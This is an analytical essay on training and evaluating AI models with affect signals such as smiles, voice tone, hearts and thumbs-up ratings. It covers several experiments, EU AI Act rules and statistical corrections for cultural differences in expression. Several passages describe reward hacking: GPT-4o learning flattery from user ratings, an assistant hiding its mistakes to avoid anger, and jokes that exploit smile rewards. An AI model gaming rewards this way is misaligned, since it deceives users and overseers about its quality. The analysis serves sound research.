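Four experiments have used people's facial reactions as a training reward or tested whether this would work. They differ most in how they assign a reward value to each reaction.

In *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016), a system learned to interpret one user's facial expressions from that user's behaviour. It controlled a simulated hand and had to choose the right grip for each object. The user could reject a grip by pressing a button, which deducted 5 points and sent the system back to the start. A webcam tracked 23 positions around the user's eyebrows and mouth, and the system learned which expressions predicted a loss of points. It then tried one grip after another until the user looked approving.

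When every round brought a new object, the user pressed the button an average of 137.4 times over 15 rounds, compared with 623.6 times for a system without a camera. This comparison overstates the camera's benefit, because the other system identified each object only by a number and so couldn't apply what it had learned about old objects to new ones. When there were only two grips to choose from, the system without a camera did better than the one that monitored the user's face.

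The single user was well trained and had instructions to be as expressive as possible. But the method is attractive for use across cultures because it doesn't depend on a smile being a good sign. Someone who always frowned at the right grip could have trained the system just as well.

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, taught a character to play a version of Super Mario. They pressed keys to mark its moves as good or bad, using a training method called TAMER. The researchers told some visitors that their facial expressions would also help train the character, but only the keypresses did, because software couldn't yet read faces accurately enough in a busy museum.

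Afterwards, the researchers used recordings of 498 people to train a neural network to predict from a trainer's face whether the keypress was positive or negative. In a simulation, a character could learn from these predictions alone. The predictions were more accurate for trainers who were told that their expressions counted, because they tended to exaggerate them. Competition between trainers also made their faces easier to read.

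The exaggeration supports the worry about Cowen and colleagues' comparison with Japan, for which they asked participants to use their faces expressively. Users of a product could exaggerate too. Once they learn that an assistant responds to smiles, some will put on smiles for it and others will find this undignified.

Jaques and colleagues recorded 28 people's unposed reactions to 334 sketches by an AI. They used earlier ratings to decide which expressions to reward, then trained the AI to draw sketches that would produce more amusement and contentment, and less concentration and sadness. In a test with 76 other people, the new sketches produced significantly more amused and fewer sad expressions than the old ones. When 79 people chose between pairs of sketches, they preferred the new ones 2,843 times and the old ones 1,770 times.

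That is good evidence that a reward based on people's facial expressions can improve something they care about. The AI learned to draw cats with larger, smiling faces. People who smile at a smiling cat probably do like the picture, but a chatbot could learn to get smiles by answering a tax question with a joke. Penalising a chatbot when users concentrate would be a serious mistake, because people also concentrate on useful answers.

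Jaques and colleagues measured each expression against the user's own average, so a user who smiles little, such as someone from a restrained culture, would need only a small smile to register as pleased. This adjustment can't help with users who smile because they are annoyed, as many of the MIT students did.

In the taxi experiment by Cui and colleagues, the game's rules set the value of each event. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so the researchers could assume that they all wanted the taxi to do well. They told viewers only that they were recording reactions for research, and didn't ask them to teach the taxi anything.

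Before training a network, six of the researchers watched viewers' faces beside a disguised version of the game and guessed which kinds of object earned the most. They averaged 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, and only one did significantly better than chance. The trained network could rank the events, and it also helped to rank a robot's attempts to sort cans for recycling, which it had not seen during training.

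None of the four experiments was designed to test whether a reward learned in one culture works in another. Cui and colleagues tested transfer between tasks, Li and colleagues varied only what they told the trainers and whether the trainers competed, and Veeriah and colleagues tested with only one user. Cui and colleagues do suggest that training on each user's own reactions might protect groups that are poorly represented in the original data.

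Their design would suit a cross-cultural test unusually well. Researchers could pay viewers in Japan and Brazil based on the same taxi's earnings, train a network on faces from one country and test it on faces from the other. Both groups would have the same reason to be pleased at the same moment, so researchers wouldn't have to compare answers on a rating scale. The payments would only need to matter about equally in both countries.

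### Voices, hearts and thumbs

In 2024, Hume AI launched a commercial voice assistant, the Empathic Voice Interface. It infers the user's mood from the voice and, as The Decoder reported, optimises its replies over time "for happiness and satisfaction". Biometric Update's *Robots that know if we’re sad or happy are coming* repeats the claim from a company release. Neither report includes evidence that users became happier or more satisfied, or explains how the company would determine this.

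Alan Cowen, the psychologist behind semantic space theory and Hume AI's chief executive at the time, argued that other AI systems rely on "superficial human ratings and instructions", which contain errors, and that an AI should learn from "proxies of human happiness" instead. He has a point about ratings, because people use the same scale very differently. But in his own study of facial reactions, a single recording was only weakly related to what people reported feeling. An assistant could do better by learning one person's habits over many conversations, but it would still need a way to check that the person was satisfied when they sounded pleased.

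Hume AI now describes its business as "the data and evaluation layer for emotionally intelligent voice AI". It offers datasets, benchmarks and feedback systems to teams that build voice models. It also offers what it calls "human preference pipelines", so at least part of its business is now finding out what people prefer.

Chat models can learn from users' reactions without a camera or microphone. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Eric Han and colleagues at Meta trained a model to predict whether a reply would receive a "Love Reaction", a heart that users can attach to a message. They then used its predictions to reward a chat model, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the number of hearts rose by 28%. The researchers warn of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what its developers wanted.

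A heart is an affect signal that users send on purpose, so software can record it directly but must still infer why they sent it. Someone may send a heart for a kind reply about a bereavement and nothing for a correct line of code. If people in some countries consider hearts too intimate for a machine, a reward pooled over all users will reflect those people's tastes less. The 2026 method that separates liking an answer from acting on that liking could help in principle, if it could learn how readily different users send hearts.

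In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a days-old update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on an explicit signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

A thumbs-up is a self-report, so it should be a better guide to satisfaction than a smile. If a reward based on thumbs-ups can encourage flattery, one based on smiles probably can too, since people often smile at compliments. The amount of flattery the model learned would then depend partly on which users it learned from, because the same compliment can please some people and embarrass others.

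### Microsoft's withdrawal and the wider argument

In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the features of its Azure Face service that inferred emotional states from faces. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had a year to stop using them. Natasha Crampton, who led the company's work on responsible AI, wrote that experts had pointed to a lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are, raised heightened privacy concerns, and questioned how well such inferences generalise across uses, regions and demographic groups.

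Microsoft also retired the features that detected smiles and estimated gender and age. It made an exception for accessibility tools, such as an app that describes people and surroundings to blind users. The decision applied only to faces, and Microsoft researchers later used SPUR to score satisfaction from the text of Copilot conversations. Other suppliers made different choices, and Network Rail's trial with Amazon's software began the same year.

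Supporters of affect signals argue that asking people for feedback takes effort and doesn't work for long. Li and colleagues note that people who train a system by pressing keys give plenty of feedback at first and very little later. A face or voice keeps providing information without any effort from the user. Jaques and colleagues also make a safety argument: an AI motivated by people's expressed satisfaction would be less likely to act against their interests. They imagine a home assistant that detects an angry tone and learns not to repeat whatever caused it.

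The safety argument works only if what people express matches what is good for them. An assistant with this reward could avoid anger by fixing its mistakes or by hiding them, and the user would sound equally calm either way.

Critics doubt that the signals mean what companies take them to mean. EPIC, an American privacy group, points out that angry people may look calm or amused to avoid conflict, and objects that the software does not address bias across cultures. Marda and Jakubowska, of the rights organisations ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, trace the problem to Ekman's theory. They argue that most commercial facial analysis assumes people display emotions the same way everywhere, and that the evidence contradicts this.

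The critics' objection is strong against software that attaches a fixed label such as "happy" to a stranger's face, as in the railway trial. It is weaker against a system that learns what one person's expressions mean from that person's own choices, as in the experiment with the simulated hand. But that system still needs the user to occasionally press a button or give a rating, so companies that want to meet the objection have to give up some of the savings that made the signals attractive.

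Better accuracy wouldn't answer every objection. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch called the railway software "discredited", but he also complained that the public was unaware of the trial, and that complaint would be more serious if the software were perfectly accurate.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act addresses both kinds of criticism. *Recital 44*, which explains one of the Act's bans, cites "serious concerns" about the science, particularly because expressions of emotion "vary considerably across cultures and situations", and even within one individual. It also cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and between schools and students.

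The Act therefore forbids AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Biometric data come from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice or way of typing. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, it also covers job applicants and people who work in virtual spaces.

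A company can't easily escape the rules by claiming that it measures satisfaction rather than emotion. The Act's examples of emotions include satisfaction and amusement (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 18*). The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the Commission's guidelines also treat attitudes as emotions under the ban, to stop anyone avoiding it by changing the terminology.

In an example from Technology's Legal Edge (2025), software used in a job interview may lawfully note that "the candidate is smiling" but may not conclude that "the candidate is happy". An employer that counted its staff's smiles at a new AI assistant and reported the total as satisfaction would presumably be drawing the same kind of unlawful conclusion.

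Written text falls outside the ban because it isn't biometric data. The ban therefore allows an employer to use software to count how often workers swear at a chatbot, but not to infer their anger from the rhythm of their typing. Validity is a weak reason for this distinction, because the use of thank-yous and swear words also varies between cultures. The distinction is easier to defend as a way to protect people's faces and voices, which are harder to control than what they type.

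The EU AI Act gives customers less protection than workers. A call centre may use software to detect impatience in callers' voices, provided that it doesn't track its employees' emotions at the same time, as Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* explains. Shops may monitor customers' emotions on the same condition. These uses count as high-risk, which will bring further obligations. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

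Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to inform the people exposed to it. William Fry's *Part 2* (2026) suggests that a video game could show a prominent notice before play begins. The European Commission specifies that the duty applies whether the system works live or analyses recordings later, but this rule doesn't require organisations to explain the system's purpose. Callers might therefore learn that software is analysing their voices, but not that it is scoring their satisfaction or training an assistant.

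The position of the main satisfaction metrics under the Act is as follows:

| Metric | Position under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| Ratings that users give when asked | Outside the rules on emotion recognition |
| Thank-yous, complaints or swear words in typed messages | Outside the rules on emotion recognition |
| Customers' satisfaction inferred from face or voice | Allowed, with a duty to inform them now and high-risk rules from December 2027 |
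| Workers' or students' satisfaction inferred from face or voice | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |

It is unclear whether the ban covers some workplace tools. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a tool that transcribes meetings and can also infer emotions. An employer-provided voice assistant that adjusts its answers when a worker sounds annoyed raises the same question. For education, the law firm CMS lists emotion detection in an online language course among the uses that the ban doesn't cover, while the Dutch data protection authority interprets the ban as including online learning.

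Using a metric that the AI Act allows may still break data protection law. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken that law by using AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees, and ordered the bank to stop. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition would have covered only the employees.

The July amendments also make it easier to look for cultural bias. To test whether software misreads people of a particular ethnic origin, a company needs data on users' ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The amended Act lets companies use such data to detect and correct bias in any AI system, when this is strictly necessary and the bias could cause serious harm such as discrimination. The new provision doesn't require companies to look for bias. Comparisons by country or language don't usually need this exception,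 so a company that already collects user ratings could check whether users' smiles and thank-yous predict those ratings equally well in Warsaw and Madrid.

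## How differences in expression distort satisfaction scores, and what corrects them

Suppose a company asks two equally large groups of users, A and B, whether its AI assistant met their needs, and 70% in each group are satisfied. Satisfied users smile in 60% of sessions in A and 25% in B, while dissatisfied users smile in 10% and 5%. (The groups and their figures are imaginary.) Out of 100 sessions in each group, the cameras record:

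| | A | B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Satisfied, smile | 42 | 17.5 |
| Satisfied, no smile | 28 | 52.5 |
| Dissatisfied, smile | 3 | 1.5 |
| Dissatisfied, no smile | 27 | 28.5 |
| **All smiles** | **45** | **19** |

The company's dashboard shows 45% for A and 19% for B, although both groups are equally satisfied.

Smiling users are about equally likely to be satisfied in the two groups (93% in A and 92% in B). But if the company counts users who don't smile as dissatisfied, it mislabels 40% of satisfied sessions in A and 75% in B. Overall, its labels are right 69% of the time in A and 46% in B. Without using cameras at all, the company could assume that everyone is satisfied and be right 70% of the time in both groups.

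Recognition errors would matter much less here. If software missed 4.5% of the smiles in B, as FaceReader did with happy Taiwanese faces in tests by Li and colleagues, B's score would fall only from 19% to about 18%.

### Why the score counts some users more than others

Let s be the share of users who are satisfied, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share who smile is then

score = hs + f(1 − s) = f + (h − f)s.

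If satisfaction rises by one percentage point, the score rises by h − f points, which is 0.5 points in A and 0.2 in B. The same change in satisfaction therefore moves the score 2.5 times as much in A as in B.

Suppose a new version of the assistant lowers satisfaction in A by 5 points, to 65%, and raises it in B by 10, to 80%. Average satisfaction rises by 2.5 points, but the average score falls by 0.25, because A's score falls by 2.5 points and B's rises by only 2. A company with few users wouldn't notice such a small drop, but one with millions would conclude that the new version is slightly worse.

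With groups of equal size, the average score falls even though average satisfaction rises whenever B gains more than A loses but less than 2.5 times as much. Collecting more sessions only makes the company more certain of the wrong answer.

### A reward learned from everyone's smiles

The same arithmetic applies if the company trains its assistant using smiles as the reward. The average reward per session is 0.32 for the old version and 0.3175 for the new one, so training would favour the old version even though the new one satisfies more people.

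*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a language model learns from yes-or-no rewards that are sometimes wrong. In the common training method it studies, the model writes several answers to one prompt and learns to favour those that score above the average. The result depends on h − f, where h is the share of good answers that are rewarded and f is the share of bad answers that are rewarded. If h − f is positive, the model improves. If it is zero, the model learns nothing useful, and if it is negative, the model learns to give bad answers. The researchers tested this by adding errors to the rewards of a small model learning to program, and its accuracy rose or fell as predicted.

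This is fairly reassuring for a company that trains a separate model for each group. Under Rad and colleagues' equations, a model trained on A's smiles would at first improve about twice as fast as one trained on B's, but both would eventually reach the same accuracy. Restraint slows learning but doesn't change its direction. However, in a country where 20% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied users smile, the model would learn to dissatisfy people.

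*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* supports the optimistic part. In that 2026 study, a model learning to program scored 0.892 when the checker rejected 5% of good answers and accepted 5% of bad ones. It scored about the same, 0.891, when the checker rejected 40% of good answers, as the smile count does in A. When both error rates were 50%, which makes h − f zero, the best score was 0.781. Most of these results come from a single run, so small differences mean little.

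A reward pooled over both groups is more dangerous because its errors favour one group's tastes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar point about human raters: neural networks can often tolerate many random mistakes in their training labels but learn mistakes that are consistently in one direction. If users in A like chatty answers and users in B like brief ones, the model will learn to be chatty with both groups. If it can tell the groups apart, for example by their language, it could instead learn a different style for each.

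When a signal is rare, large differences in users' influence on the reward can be easy to miss. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta's users attached a heart to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. If 70% of messages are satisfying and only those receive hearts, about 0.14% of satisfying messages get one. If people in one country send hearts three times as readily, their rate is still only 0.43%, but a satisfied user there counts three times as much in the reward.

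### What measurement invariance requires

*Consequences of Disregarding Metric Invariance on Diagnosis and Prognosis Using Psychological Tests* (Blanco-Canitrot, Alvarado and Ondé, 2018) calls a scale invariant if people with the same level of a trait are equally likely to get a given score, whatever group they belong to. Scoring satisfaction by smiles does not meet this definition, because a satisfied user has a 60% chance of scoring a point in A and a 25% chance in B.

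Psychologists distinguish several levels of invariance, and each permits a different comparison. The weakest, configural invariance, requires the same signals to measure the same thing in each group. The example meets this requirement because satisfied users smile more than dissatisfied ones in both A and B.

Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. A loading is how much a signal changes when the trait rises by one unit, which here is h − f. In the example, the loading is 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B, so metric invariance fails. If the rates in B were instead 55% and 5%, the loadings would be equal, and the dashboard would correctly show that the new version is better on average. It would still show 40% for B and 45% for A before the change, so the company could compare changes in satisfaction but not levels.

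To compare satisfaction levels between A and B, the company needs scalar invariance, which also requires equal intercepts. The intercept is the expected score at a fixed level of satisfaction, and for dissatisfied users it is the false-alarm rate, f. If A and B have the same h and the same f, equal scores mean equal satisfaction.

A fourth level requires equal leftover noise, but for a yes-or-no signal like this one, h and f already determine the noise. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, which validated a test with yes-or-no scoring, didn't test that level separately. It found that the thresholds, which serve as intercepts, were comparable across gender, age and education but not across occupations, so a test can be suitable for only some group comparisons.

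The dashboard alone can't show which satisfaction level is correct. The company would see B's 19% if 70% of users were satisfied and smiled at B's rates, but also if 18% were satisfied and smiled at A's rates. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) addresses a similar problem in cross-cultural surveys that measure something with a single question, and examines which parts of the model researchers can estimate meaningfully.

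Adding other signals helps only if they don't share the same bias. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) explains that test designers often look for biased questions by comparing people with the same total score. A company could likewise test smiles for bias by comparing users with the same combined total of smiles, thank-yous and warm tones of voice. But if people in one culture are restrained in all three, their smiles will be in line with their totals and will look unbiased. The company needs evidence of satisfaction that doesn't depend on how expressive people are.

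*Position* (2025) points out that a failure of invariance may also mean the groups are judging different things. If "satisfied" means "it solved my problem" to users in A and "it treated me with respect" to users in B, no adjustment to the smile count will make their scores comparable.

### Normalising within each group

Within-group normalisation, which Cowen and colleagues used to predict feelings across countries, rescales each score by the group's own average and standard deviation.

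Normalising scores within each group is useless for comparing satisfaction between groups, because it gives every group an average of zero. If only 40% of users in B were satisfied, 13% would smile instead of 19%, but B's normalised average would still be zero, and the company would have erased a gap of 30 points. Moeller (2015), in *A word on standardization in longitudinal studies*, warns against standardising scores within groups and then comparing the groups' averages.

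The company could fix each group's average and standard deviation at their values before the new version, so that later scores show some of the change. But the new version would lower A's normalised score by 0.050 and raise B's by 0.051, so the average would barely move even though satisfaction rose by 2.5 points. Dividing by the standard deviation only reduces A's influence from 2.5 times B's to about twice. To equalise their influence, the company would have to divide by h − f, which it can't calculate from smiles alone.

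Moeller instead recommends rescaling answers by the lowest and highest possible values, which preserves differences between groups. That works for questionnaires with different scales, but smiles are already scored 0 or 1 in both groups, so the dashboard would still show 45% and 19%.

Normalisation does suit comparisons within a group. If the company wants to know which of two answers users in B prefer, it doesn't matter that normalisation sets B's average to zero.

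### Solving for satisfaction

If the company knows h and f for each group, it can rearrange the equation for the score:

s = (score − f) / (h − f).

The correction gives (0.45 − 0.10) / 0.5 = 70% for A and (0.19 − 0.05) / 0.2 = 70% for B. After the new version, it gives 65% for A and 80% for B, so the corrected scores show the improvement that the dashboard did not show.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI systems that grade other AI systems' answers. It estimates h and f from a sample of the graded answers that people have also judged. To estimate them for smiles, the company would need users in each group to rate some of their recorded sessions.

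The formula can give impossible answers. If smiles appeared in only 4% of B's sessions in a quiet week, it would estimate satisfaction at −5%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, sets negative estimates to zero.

#### Borrowing another group's rates

If a company had ratings only from A and used A's rates for everyone, it would estimate satisfaction in B at 18% before the new version and 22% after, and conclude that average satisfaction had fallen by half a point. The uncorrected score fell by less, so this correction would make the estimate of the change worse.

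Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in a real comparison of two language models. On biology questions, one model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other. Raw scores from an AI judge put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. With separate rates, the estimate was close to zero, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −64 to +53 points, which reflected the uncertainty but was too wide to show which model was better. The interval was this wide because the judge could barely distinguish the more accurate model's right answers from its wrong ones, with an h − f of only 0.09.

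Fiedler recommends publishing h − f for each model, with its uncertainty, and making weaker claims when h − f is low or differs between models. A company comparing countries could do the same for each country.

#### How many sessions and ratings it takes

Even if the company knew the rates exactly, its estimate for B would be noisier. If p is the share of users who smile and n is the number of sessions, the variance of the estimate is

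p(1 − p) / (n(h − f)²).

This variance is 0.99/n in A and 3.85/n in B, so B needs about 3.9 times as many sessions for the same precision. For a standard error (the typical size of a sampling error) of one percentage point, the company needs about 9,900 sessions in A and 38,500 in B.

The company can easily record many sessions of a popular product, but ratings are harder to collect. Suppose it collects 1,000 ratings from each group to estimate h and f. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the standard error would be at least 2.8 points in A and 6.0 in B, however many other sessions the cameras recorded. If the company ignored the smiles and averaged the 1,000 ratings, the standard error would be only 1.4 points in either group.

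The correction is therefore worthwhile only if the company reuses the rates later without asking users again. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when satisfaction has changed since the ratings were collected, as long as h and f haven't. But a product change can easily alter them. If the assistant starts telling jokes, satisfied users in A might smile in 70% of sessions and dissatisfied ones in 20%. The score would rise to 55%, and the formula with the old rates would give 90% satisfaction, although the true figure was still 70%.

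A newer method, prediction-powered inference, avoids some of these problems by starting from the ratings and using smiles only to adjust them. Suppose that of the 1,000 users in B who gave ratings, 72% are satisfied and 21% smiled, while 19% of all users in B smiled. Because the raters smiled slightly more than users overall, they may also be slightly more satisfied. The method multiplies the 2-point difference in smiling by a weight, here about 0.27, and subtracts the result from 72%, which gives an estimate of about 71.5%.

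When a signal is weak, the method gives it less weight and relies more on the ratings. This makes it safer, and it was the most dependable method in Fiedler's tests, although it overestimated the difference between the two models in biology. With this method and unlimited recordings, 1,000 ratings plus smiles are about as precise as 1,270 ratings alone in A and 1,060 in B. For B, a company could reasonably decide that collecting 60 more ratings is easier than recording everyone's face.

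#### Correcting the reward

The company can also build the correction into a training reward. In group A, the assistant would get 1.8 for a smile and −0.2 for no smile. In group B, it would get 4.75 for a smile and −0.25 for no smile. Its reward would then average 1 for satisfied users and 0 for dissatisfied ones in both groups, so the new version would get the higher average reward.

But this correction makes the reward easier to exploit where people smile least. If a joke made an extra 10% of users smile without helping them, the reward would increase as much as it would for a 50-point rise in satisfaction in B, or a 20-point rise in A. The correction assumes that the relationship between smiles and satisfaction stays the same, but training rewards the assistant for finding ways to change it.

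Correcting the scores also leaves open how much each group should count. If group A provided 80% of the sessions, average satisfaction would fall by 2 points under the new version, even with perfect measurement. The company could weight the groups equally, weight them by users instead of sessions, or reject any version that makes one group much worse off. No statistical method can make that choice, but separate figures for A and B would at least show that the company has to make it.

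### Learning each user's habits

A per-user baseline compares a user's current behaviour with their own past behaviour. Cowen and colleagues found far more variation between individuals than between countries, so a per-user baseline should correct errors that a group average would miss. The company also doesn't have to decide which culture a user belongs to.

The simplest per-user correction subtracts each user's average number of smiles. Like normalising by group, this removes real differences in satisfaction along with differences in expression. Someone who is satisfied in 95% of sessions and someone who is satisfied in 40% would both average zero. The score could show that a user is happier than last month, but not that one user is happier than another.

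To compare users, the company must estimate h and f for each of them, which takes a long history of smiles and ratings. At B's average rates, about 35% of users won't have smiled after five sessions, compared with 5% in A. The false-alarm rate takes even longer to estimate. Only 30% of a typical user's sessions in B are dissatisfying, and 5% of those include a smile, so the company would wait an average of 67 sessions for the first smile in a dissatisfying session.

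A practical compromise is to start with the rates for all users and give more weight to each person's own rates as their ratings accumulate. New users would then get the least accurate scores, and a company entering a country would have mostly new users there.

### Asking the user

Asking users directly avoids having to interpret smiles, but response styles affect ratings, so ratings have hit and false-alarm rates too. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied in both A and B. In A, 95% of satisfied users choose "satisfied" when asked, as do 20% of dissatisfied users, out of politeness. In B, where people use the label more sparingly, the figures are 80% and 10%. The survey would report 72.5% satisfaction in A and 59% in B.

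That 13.5-point gap is wrong, but only about half as large as the gap in smiles. More importantly, h − f is 0.75 in A and 0.70 in B, so the survey counts the two groups almost equally. The new version would raise the average rating by about 1.6 points, which is the right direction.

The bias also affects any correction that treats ratings as the truth. If the company used these ratings to estimate h and f for smiles, the formula would return 59% for B, not 70%. An affect signal can't be more valid across cultures than the ratings used to check it, unless the company has other evidence, such as whether users finished their task.

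Ratings can be adjusted for response style, but the results are uncertain. *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons* found that adjusted and unadjusted data could lead to very different conclusions, and recommended trying several adjustments because nobody knows which is best. *Well-being as a function of person-country fit in human values* did not subtract each person's average answer, partly because earlier research had found that doing so made measures less comparable across groups.

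### Equal errors or equal meaning

A company that wants to treat groups fairly might ask for equal error rates, so that the software recognises the same share of satisfied users in A and B. It might also want the scores to be calibrated, meaning that in both groups, 93% of the users rated "93% likely to be satisfied" are in fact satisfied.

A smile indicates satisfaction about equally reliably in groups A and B (93% and 92%), but the software misses far more satisfied users in B. The company could make the error rates almost equal by ignoring 58% of A's smiles at random. The software would then recognise 25% of satisfied users in both groups, which is equal treatment in one sense but doesn't help anyone in B.

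The two aims conflict more deeply if the groups differ in satisfaction. Suppose people in both groups smile at the same rates, 60% when satisfied and 10% when dissatisfied, but only 40% of people in B are satisfied. The error rates are then equal, but out of every 100 users in B, 24 satisfied and 6 dissatisfied users would smile. A smile would therefore mean an 80% chance of satisfaction in B, compared with 93% in A.

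*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that no scoring system can escape this conflict unless it makes perfect predictions or the groups have equal rates of the thing it predicts. The argument works for any score between 0 and 1. Let y be the average score of satisfied users and x the average score of dissatisfied ones, and require both to be the same in each group. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score must equal the share of its members who are satisfied:

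A: 0.7y + 0.3x = 0.7

B: 0.4y + 0.6x = 0.4

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so every satisfied user scores 1 and every dissatisfied user scores 0.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that scores can be calibrated while the decisions based on them have equal error rates. A company could publish calibrated estimates of satisfaction but use different rules in A and B to decide whom to offer help. This only partly resolves the conflict, because users with the same score may then be treated differently.

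Psychologists have faced this choice in tests for jobs and universities. Wijsen, Borsboom and Alexandrova (2021), in *Values in Psychometrics*, explain that a test that measures ability the same way in every group generally won't predict success the same way in every group. They argue that choosing a definition of fairness is a value judgement that can't be made on technical criteria alone.

The choice depends partly on what the satisfaction score is for. To compare satisfaction between countries, a company needs equal scores to mean equal satisfaction. To decide who gets help, it should consider how many dissatisfied users the score misses in each group. For a pooled reward, it needs h − f to be equal across groups, or one group's preferences will count for more.

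### What it costs to sort users by culture

To correct scores by group, the company must decide which group each user belongs to. Country and language settings are easy to collect but crude. Ethnicity may seem more relevant, but it is sensitive information, and guessing it from a face is intrusive and unreliable.

Small errors in sorting users into groups can greatly distort satisfaction estimates. Suppose 10% of the users labelled B have moved from A and still smile as people in A do. The score for B rises from 19% to 21.6%, and correcting it with B's rates gives 83% satisfaction instead of 70%. The company can avoid this error if the users who give ratings include the same share of migrants, but people who have moved may differ from others in their willingness to answer a survey.

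Research on culture-aware software often uses very broad groups. *Beyond Universality*, for example, treats South Asians as a single group, whereas another face dataset separates regional groups within India. *Is Micro-expression Ethnic Leaning?* (2025) adds ethnic labels to a model that interprets very brief facial movements. A company using such a model on its customers would have to ask for their ethnicity or infer it.

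Even accurate sorting can lead to stereotyping. In A, 51% of users who don't smile are satisfied, compared with 65% in B. If the assistant offers help whenever it estimates the chance of satisfaction at below 60%, it will help 27 of every 30 dissatisfied users in A and none in B, because it has learned that people in B seldom smile. This happens even though each estimate is correct on average.

If the company changed the cut-off for B to 70%, the assistant would offer help to 95% of dissatisfied users in B, but it would also interrupt 75% of satisfied users there, compared with 40% in A. The assistant would do better to ask users in both groups whether the answer helped.

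These risks are smaller if the company uses group membership only to check and correct its overall figures. It can ask volunteers for their background along with their ratings, calculate h and f for each group, and never attach a cultural label to anyone else. The company still needs to know roughly how many of its users belong to each group. To correct a single user's score, it would have to learn from that user's own ratings.
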